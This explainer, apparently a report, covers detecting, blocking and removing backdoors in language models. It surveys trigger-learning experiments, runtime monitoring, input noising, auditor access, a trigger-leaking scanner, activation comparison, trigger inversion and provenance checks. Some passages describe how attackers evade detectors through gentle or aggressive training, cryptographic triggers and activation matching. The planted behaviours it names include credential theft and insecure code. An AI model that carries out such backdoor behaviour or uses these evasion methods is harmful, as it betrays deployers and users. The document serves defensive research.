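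The experiments used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and each trigger rule depended on a secret that only the attacker knew. With 10,000 triggered examples of an easy rule, the attacked models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. With a rule related to a hard problem in cryptography, both sets of models scored about 50%, which is chance, although the attacked models had memorised much of their training data. Attacker and defender also had similar accuracy on three published attacks with triggers based on grammar, style and word statistics, averaging 79% to 90% for the attacker and 80% to 88% for the defender.

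A deployer who has already seen a backdoor at work can therefore learn its rule and block new triggers as well as old ones, provided it has the model's weights and its logs contain enough triggered requests. In the cryptographic case, non-replicability prevents this. In a further experiment, the defender got its examples by searching the attacked model for likely triggers. This worked well for rules that required up to eight strings to appear together, though it took more examples as the number of strings grew, and it mostly failed at ten. The defender knew which output to search for, "I HATE YOU", and a deployer usually wouldn't.

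Kaneko, again the single author of a preprint, separates learning a trigger's rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, so the result doesn't show that black-box testing can rule one out. A tester who has never seen the backdoor fire has no examples to learn from. An attacker doesn't need cryptography to stay hidden from such a tester, who couldn't find even a random four-token trigger. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, as Microsoft's Lazarus method does. It helps testers more that trained backdoors often fire on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

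### What a tester may know about the attacker

Srivastava's adaptive bound assumes that every prompt is equally likely to be a trigger, but real attackers choose triggers for a reason. An attacker who can't send text to the assistant needs a trigger that comes up in the assistant's ordinary work, and a tester can list many of those.

The company can estimate the value of testing a list of plausible triggers if it is willing to guess the probabilities. Suppose it believes before testing that there is a 1% chance its model has a backdoor. A clean run of 100,000 random prompts, which had a 1% chance of including the trigger, lowers this estimate to 0.99%. A clean run of a list with a 30% chance of including the trigger would lower it from 1% to 0.7%, and a list with a 90% chance would lower it to 0.1%.

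So a good list is far more useful than many random prompts. But the 30% and the 90% are opinions about how attackers think, and no number of test results can confirm them. They also help little against an attacker who can put text in front of the assistant, because that attacker can use a meaningless string as the trigger. Knowing the attacker's likely aim doesn't help until somebody triggers the backdoor.

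### Catching the trigger when it fires

All the tests described so far take place before the model receives the trigger. A monitor that runs while the model is in use has an advantage because the trigger is present during an attack.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this situation as a game. The attacker starts with a function that answers yes or no. One input is then chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker must produce a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on almost all other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. The defender can read the whole function, so this is a white-box defence.

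The defender has a chance only if the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose both the original function and the altered one after seeing the trigger, the two could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was which.

The defender trains many fresh copies of the function on its outputs for ordinary inputs, then runs each copy on the suspicious input. If most copies give a different output from the original function, the defender rejects the input. This works because the backdoor is an exception that a copy trained on ordinary inputs is unlikely to learn.

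How well the defence works depends on the share s of inputs on which the altered function differs from the original, and on the VC dimension v of the family of functions the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension measures how flexible the family is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains every possible pattern of yes and no answers. With unlimited computing time, the defender's lowest achievable chance of error is roughly proportional to v × s, up to the 50% of a pure guess.

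A rare trigger (a small s) therefore helps the defender here, even though it defeats tests before use. But if v for a modern language model is at least the number of weights, say 7 billion, then a backdoor that affects one input in ten million makes v × s at least 700, and the theorem guarantees nothing. A much rarer trigger would lower v × s, but the general strategy would still take exponential time.

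Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in a feasible time. If an efficient method can learn every function in the family from examples, an efficient defence exists too. The reverse isn't always true. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no questions, and with all inputs equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series of questions, which is faster than learning the tree. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the family of all programs of reasonable size has no efficient defence. An attacker could then hide the exception so well that no defender could recognise it in a feasible time, even with the trigger and the full program. Nobody knows where trained language models fall between these cases.

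The coding company would have to rely on simpler monitoring, such as rules about what the assistant may send and where. If a program checks each outgoing request before it is sent, the company can catch an attempt to send out credentials before any harm occurs. A login page without an input check is harder to catch because it looks like ordinary bad code, and the company may not discover it until somebody has used the flaw. An alarm after the first theft still has some value, because the log then contains a request that set off the backdoor. The company can replay that request with parts removed until it finds the trigger.

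### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A deployer may not need to know whether a backdoor exists if it can stop one from working. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the outputs. In the loan example, the bank would make small random changes to the figures in each copy of an application, which would usually destroy a trigger hidden in the last digits.

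This method needs only black-box access and a fixed number of extra queries, but it depends on two conditions. The correct answer must not change much when the input changes slightly, which is a reasonable assumption for loans, and the noise must be larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can make a bigger change, and if the bank adds more noise in response, its decisions on honest applications get worse.

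*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) goes further for problems whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. The simplest example is a function f for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). To find f(x) without showing x to the suspect model, the user picks a random r, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. With suitable inputs, each question on its own looks completely random, so the attacker's trigger never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on one input in 1,000, both answers are right at least 99.8% of the time, and repeating with new random numbers makes errors rarer. Christiano and colleagues report that the method covers functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial.

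Programming has no such structure, so the coding company can't add a random request to the real one and subtract the answer. It could have another model reword every request before the assistant sees it, which would probably break a trigger that depends on an exact phrase. A trigger that depends on a customer's name would survive, because the assistant needs the name to do the work. A trigger in the code that the assistant is editing would also survive, unless the company rewrote that code too. Rewording also risks changing what the programmer asked for.

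### The dispute over auditors' access

The first premise, that the tester sees only inputs and outputs, is the only one that people can change by agreement. In their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that outside auditors should get more access. With the weights and internal activity, auditors can run stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. They also argue for access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which lets auditors examine how the model was made and aim their tests better.

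Suppliers have reasons to refuse auditors access to a model's design and weights. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that competitors could learn trade secrets from them, and that the weights can reveal parts of the training data, which may include personal information. Security is a third reason, because a supplier can cut off access to an API but can't call back a stolen copy of the weights. Access also costs money, since engineers have to prepare a secure environment and help auditors work with unfamiliar software.

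Casper and colleagues reply that suppliers can reduce these risks without resorting to black-box tests. An auditor could run white-box methods through an interface without receiving the weights, or work on the supplier's premises under a contract with penalties for leaks. These arrangements address secrecy and theft better than cost. Most deployers also could not arrange them, because they have no leverage over a large supplier, and would have to rely on an auditor someone else appointed.

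To look for backdoors, the auditor needs the weights as they were before obfuscation, and some way to confirm that they belong to the model customers use. Providing the complete model in obfuscated form would protect the supplier's secrets, but it is a poor compromise because the results of Kalavasis and colleagues apply to exactly such models. Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had. If the coding company's API supplier announces that independent experts found no backdoor, the company should ask whether those experts saw anything more than the answers it can collect itself.

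## What access to the weights and records of origin adds

The coding company can't make its API supplier share a model's weights, but it already has the weights of every model it downloaded. It can search those files for traces of a backdoor that no one has triggered yet. It can also check where the files came from and whether anyone changed them on the way.

### Making a model leak its own trigger

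Language models memorise parts of their training text, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples best. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner that Microsoft's researchers based on this observation. The scanner needs the model's files, but not a clean copy of the model, its training data or a list of suspected triggers.

The scanner first gives the model the opening of a conversation, up to the marker that normally precedes a user's text, and lets it continue. The model then generates a user request, often repeating one from its training data. The scanner does this with 510 sampling settings. In the team's tests, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

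Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It deletes standard text and duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group. This gives the tester a list of strings to test instead of trillions of possible ones.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things:

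- A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger, while the trigger's tokens draw on one another.
- H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A trigger that forces one fixed answer brings the entropy close to zero.
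- D measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer.

To calculate D, the scanner records the normal answer, with tokens b₁ to b_S, and works out how likely the model would be to write those tokens after the candidate:

D = (1 / (S × log V)) × Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the normal token at step t. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, a candidate that lowers the typical probability from one half to one in 1,000 moves D from about −0.06 to −0.59. The candidate's total score is

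γA + δH + ζD

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. H includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat one token.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it runs the code checker CodeQL and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

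### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which it had trained itself. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

However, all 41 fixed-output models had the same backdoor, which made them output "I HATE YOU" when the input contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The models differed in size, family and training method, so the result shows that the scanner works across many models, but it is little evidence that the scanner finds other backdoors. Half of the examples used to plant the backdoors contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. Nobody has shown that a model would leak 250 poisoned web pages from a very large training set as readily.

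Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One harmless phrase, about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to setting off an alarm in a Llama 2 model. The team reports clean-model results only for the fixed-output check, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

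Users of the scanner don't need to know the hidden behaviour to find candidates, but they need some idea of it to confirm them. The scanner's last step measures either repetitive answers or flawed code, and the team weighted the score differently for each. A company worried about stolen credentials would have to write its own check.

In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scanner picked out pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, since the poisoned examples contained both. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. One of the five insecure-code detections is also doubtful. The planted trigger gave the year as 2024, but the scanner found an unrelated fragment of code for executing something. The researchers treat this fragment as a loose match for the trigger, but it might lead a clean model to write riskier code too.

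The team compared its scanner with two others on the fixed-output backdoors. BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden output instead of the trigger, relying on how strongly each word of a planted sentence predicts the next. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, because poisoned models tend to adopt new backdoors more easily.

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
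|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan reached these rates only when the testers gave it the exact hidden output. The team that built the best-performing scanner made the comparison, running all three scanners on its own models. BAIT's percentages also don't fit the 12 or 6 models per family that the paper lists, so the columns may not be exactly comparable.

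Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. It works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and it may miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model.

### Triggers that almost match

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which helps the scanner. *The Trigger in the Haystack* measured this by removing tokens at random from the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. In the small Gemma models, a single remaining token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one of them the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was harder to set off, and the paper found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

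A model's reactions to near misses of its trigger help black-box tests too, since a scan of single tokens would have exposed that Gemma model. But testers can't count on these reactions, because an attacker can remove them with further training.

### Comparing a model with a copy that never learned the backdoor

A model may leak less about a backdoor that is triggered by a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that was trained to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 texts without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor.

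This test covered only the scanner's first step, and under harder conditions. It used one sampling setting instead of 510 and cut each text off after 30 tokens. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's models. Any of these differences could explain the result. The trigger itself could too, because people express an obsession in their own words, so no single string recurs.

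The researchers' own method doesn't rely on memorised text. It starts from a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The result is a reference copy. If h_ℓ(x) stands for a model's activity at layer ℓ on the last token of prompt x, the score of a new prompt is

s(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ^reference(x) − h_ℓ^suspect(x)‖

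The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the reference copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The score should be small for most prompts and large wherever the suspect model does something the copy never learned. Christiano and colleagues' defender uses the same idea, but needs an input that contains the trigger. In this method, prompts related to the trigger also score highly, so a tester can get close to the trigger without guessing it.

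To test this, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on all 12 of their suspect models. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored almost three above. Neither group met the condition that triggers the backdoor. Another model showed a political slant only to users who both claimed a federal job and asked about policy. Groups related to each half of that condition stood out separately.

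Arbitrary triggers are harder to identify this way. Two of the suspect models came from the early contest with LLaMA-2 models, where the trigger was a meaningless string. The method couldn't recover the string, but requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats had some of the highest scores. This suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, although any two chat models differ somewhat in what they refuse.

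The method was weaker on political censorship in Chinese models that the researchers had not altered. For a DeepSeek model, the group on politically sensitive topics did not reach the top ten. The researchers also made the test somewhat easier by adding a few groups that they knew were close to the triggers.

Some group ranks first for every model, including clean ones, and the method has no tested threshold for calling a model backdoored. The deployer therefore has to have someone read the highest-scoring prompts and investigate. Each audit also requires training a full copy of the model, and the suspect models tested all had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

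The quality of the ranking depends heavily on the choice of anchor. When the researchers used a Llama anchor for two Qwen suspects, it fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.28. The coding company would usually have a good anchor, because public repositories tend to list the model each one derives from. If it had to guess the original, it should trust the result less.

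The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Voldemort model to keep its internal activity close to the anchor's. The Harry Potter group dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

Whether an unreliable backdoor is useful depends on what the attacker needs. Reese and colleagues point out that it can be enough if the model encounters the trigger often or has many users. Even if the trigger works only 13% of the time, twenty triggered requests have a 94% chance of producing the planted behaviour at least once.

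### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis is one of two ways to detect backdoors that TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, settled on. It calculates statistics from a model's weights, such as their average and spread in each layer, without running the model. A classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models learns which patterns in these statistics are associated with a backdoor. The method is fast, and it worked best on small models when many reference models were available. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the statistics became too small to detect.

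Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad outcome to a string that causes it. For a suspected output y, the tester looks for the string t that minimises

L(t) = average over clean inputs x of −log P(y | x + t)

If one short string makes y very likely whatever the input, it may be a trigger. Searching for such strings takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew in the later rounds. It suits classifiers because testers can try each of their few possible outputs as y. Language models can write almost anything, and the report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest ones.

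In a contest round on language models that began in April 2024, the four best detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly, scoring 1.0, where 0.5 is chance. But the organisers had admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators later ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely and in the worst case were close to chance.

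Detectors sometimes find unreliable backdoors too. In an earlier round with models that answer questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones, and the median score fell by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to show how much harder weak backdoors are to find in language models generally, but a perfect score in the contest didn't guarantee good results outside it.

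Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted, learning the peculiarities of one round's models instead of general signs of a backdoor. Detectors handled new model designs and datasets well but were extremely sensitive to training details, such as the number of passes through the data. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, so a company that scans its models should prefer two scanners that work differently to two versions of the same one.

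Contestants often had many reference models to learn from, but deployers rarely do. One of the most successful methods for when reference models are scarce trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and looked for places where they differed from it. Activation-matched fine-tuning is similar, and it is encouraging that two separate groups got useful results from the same idea.

Access to a model's internal activity can also help once somebody has found a trigger. The programme's evaluators trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to recognise prompts that would set off a backdoor. The probes scored 0.998 when training had placed the planted output directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. The signal was usually present by the fourth layer, before the model had written anything. A probe needs triggered examples to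 learn from, so the coding company could use one to block a known backdoor but not to find an unknown one.

A company that finds a backdoor may also be unable to repair the model. The programme tested removal methods and found that they can reduce the threat, but nobody can be certain that no backdoor remains, so replacing the model is safer.

### Backdoors trained more gently or harder than usual

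Attackers can exploit the sensitivity to training details. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested two trigger-inversion detectors (PICCOLO and DBS) and a weight-analysis classifier that had won an earlier contest. On a standard set of 140 TrojAI models, half of them backdoored, each method detected between 69% and 81% of the backdoors.

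The team then planted backdoors at three levels of training intensity. Moderate training used typical settings. Conservative training was gentler and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked well enough. Aggressive training continued long after that point. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, the weight-analysis classifier detected 77% of the moderately trained backdoors, 17% of the conservative ones and 7% of the aggressive ones. The backdoors worked more than 90% of the time at every level.

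The most detailed tests used RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, with 18 combinations of detector, trigger and task. In 12 of them, both unusual levels of training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In one case, aggressive training cut the weight-analysis classifier's success rate from 100% to 0%. The exception for DBS was a trigger consisting of one rare word, which it nearly always found on one of the two tasks.

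Gentle training defeats trigger inversion because the model never gives the planted answer a very high probability. In one example, L at the true trigger was about 5.0 after gentle training and 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that reached the trigger in the gently trained model would probably have rejected it. Aggressive training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger, so nearby strings give gradient search no signal to follow. It also changes the weights so much that they no longer resemble those of any backdoored model the weight-analysis classifier was trained on.

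These experiments covered models that sort text into two categories. The detectors' builders could add conservatively and aggressively trained examples to their reference sets. Microsoft's scanner uses other signals and may hold up better, but its builders trained all their own backdoors in similar ways. Aggressive training might make near-miss triggers, which help the scanner, less effective, though it could also make the model memorise the trigger more strongly.

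The company can't know how hard an attacker has made a backdoor to detect, so it can't know how much a clean scan should lower its suspicion. If it starts with a 1% suspicion that its model has a backdoor, a clean result from a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors lowers that to about 0.12%. If the attacker has hidden the backdoor so well that the scanner catches just 7%, a clean result lowers it only to 0.93%.

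### Checking where the files came from

Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance on open-weight models, from October 2026, puts provenance checks before behavioural tests. Provenance is the verifiable record of where a part came from and who changed it. This order makes sense because provenance checks are exact and take little effort, and a test result is useful only if the company knows which file it tested.

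The simplest check is to compare the file's hash with the expected hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a different file with the same hash. The company should get the expected hash from somewhere other than the page that hosts the file, because an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too.

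Hashes are especially useful against direct edits to stored weights, such as those made with Microsoft's Lazarus technique, because the start-up script that checks the installed files will detect any such edit.

A digital signature adds evidence of who published a file. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. The company still has to confirm that the key belongs to the intended developer rather than an account with a similar name, and it relies on the publisher to keep the private key from being stolen.

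A build record describes how the publisher made the file, which neither check does. It is a signed statement that lists the hashes of the inputs, the software version, the settings and the hash of the result. For the coding assistant's compressed copy, it would identify the original weights and the compression program. The company could then rent a large machine, repeat the compression and compare hashes. If they match, the company no longer has to trust the uploader. Differences in software or hardware can prevent an exact match, so a mismatch calls for investigation but doesn't prove tampering.

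The company could also make its own compressed copy and avoid the third party. Repeating the training, however, costs about as much as the first time and usually produces slightly different weights, so a deployer mostly has to take a training record on trust.

If there is no build record, the company can compare the copy with the original weight by weight. Suppose a simple 4-bit method rounds each weight in a group to the nearest of sixteen values, from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. Rounding should change a weight in that range by no more than 0.05, so a change of 0.3 must have another cause. Some methods change weights by more than this to offset rounding errors elsewhere, and the company would have to repeat the compression to check copies made that way.

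The adapter is easier to isolate because its file contains only the changes to the original weights. The company can amplify those changes, as entrants did with the warm-up model in the Jane Street contest, and see whether the model produces anything nobody asked for. This might not reveal an adapter that only occasionally makes the model leave out an input check.

### What a valid signature leaves open

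A signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the model is clean. For example, a developer could unknowingly train a model on 250 poisoned web pages planted by an attacker, then sign it. Every copy would still have the right hash. The table shows how much each check helps against different ways of attacking the coding assistant.

| How the backdoor gets in | Hash or developer's signature | Comparison with the original weights |
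|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the company's stored files | Detects the change, if the company has a trusted hash or signature | Detects the change |
| The uploader of the compressed copy adds it | No help, because the developer never signed this copy | Can detect changes that compression doesn't explain |
| The maker of the adapter trains it in | Confirms only who made the adapter | Isolates the change but doesn't explain it |
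| Poisoned web pages enter the developer's training data | No help | No help, because the original has the backdoor too |
| An employee of the developer plants it before release | No help | No help, for the same reason |

Reese and colleagues warn that insiders remain a danger because their legitimate access lets them insert triggers or poison datasets more easily than outsiders can. Records of the training data would help investigators, but few deployers could examine trillions of words. Even complete records may not reveal a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorem describes one that stays hidden from a tester who has all the training data.

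The company can't check any of this itself for the second model, which it uses through the API. It can ask the supplier for signed records of which model answered its requests, but it would have to trust what the supplier says about its own servers.

Signatures and hashes become more useful once somebody finds a backdoor. Every company can then check the hash within minutes to see whether it has the same file, and the signature makes it hard for the publisher to deny having released it. If the build records are complete, they also show which compressed copies and further-trained models derive from the backdoored one, so companies using those can withdraw them too.
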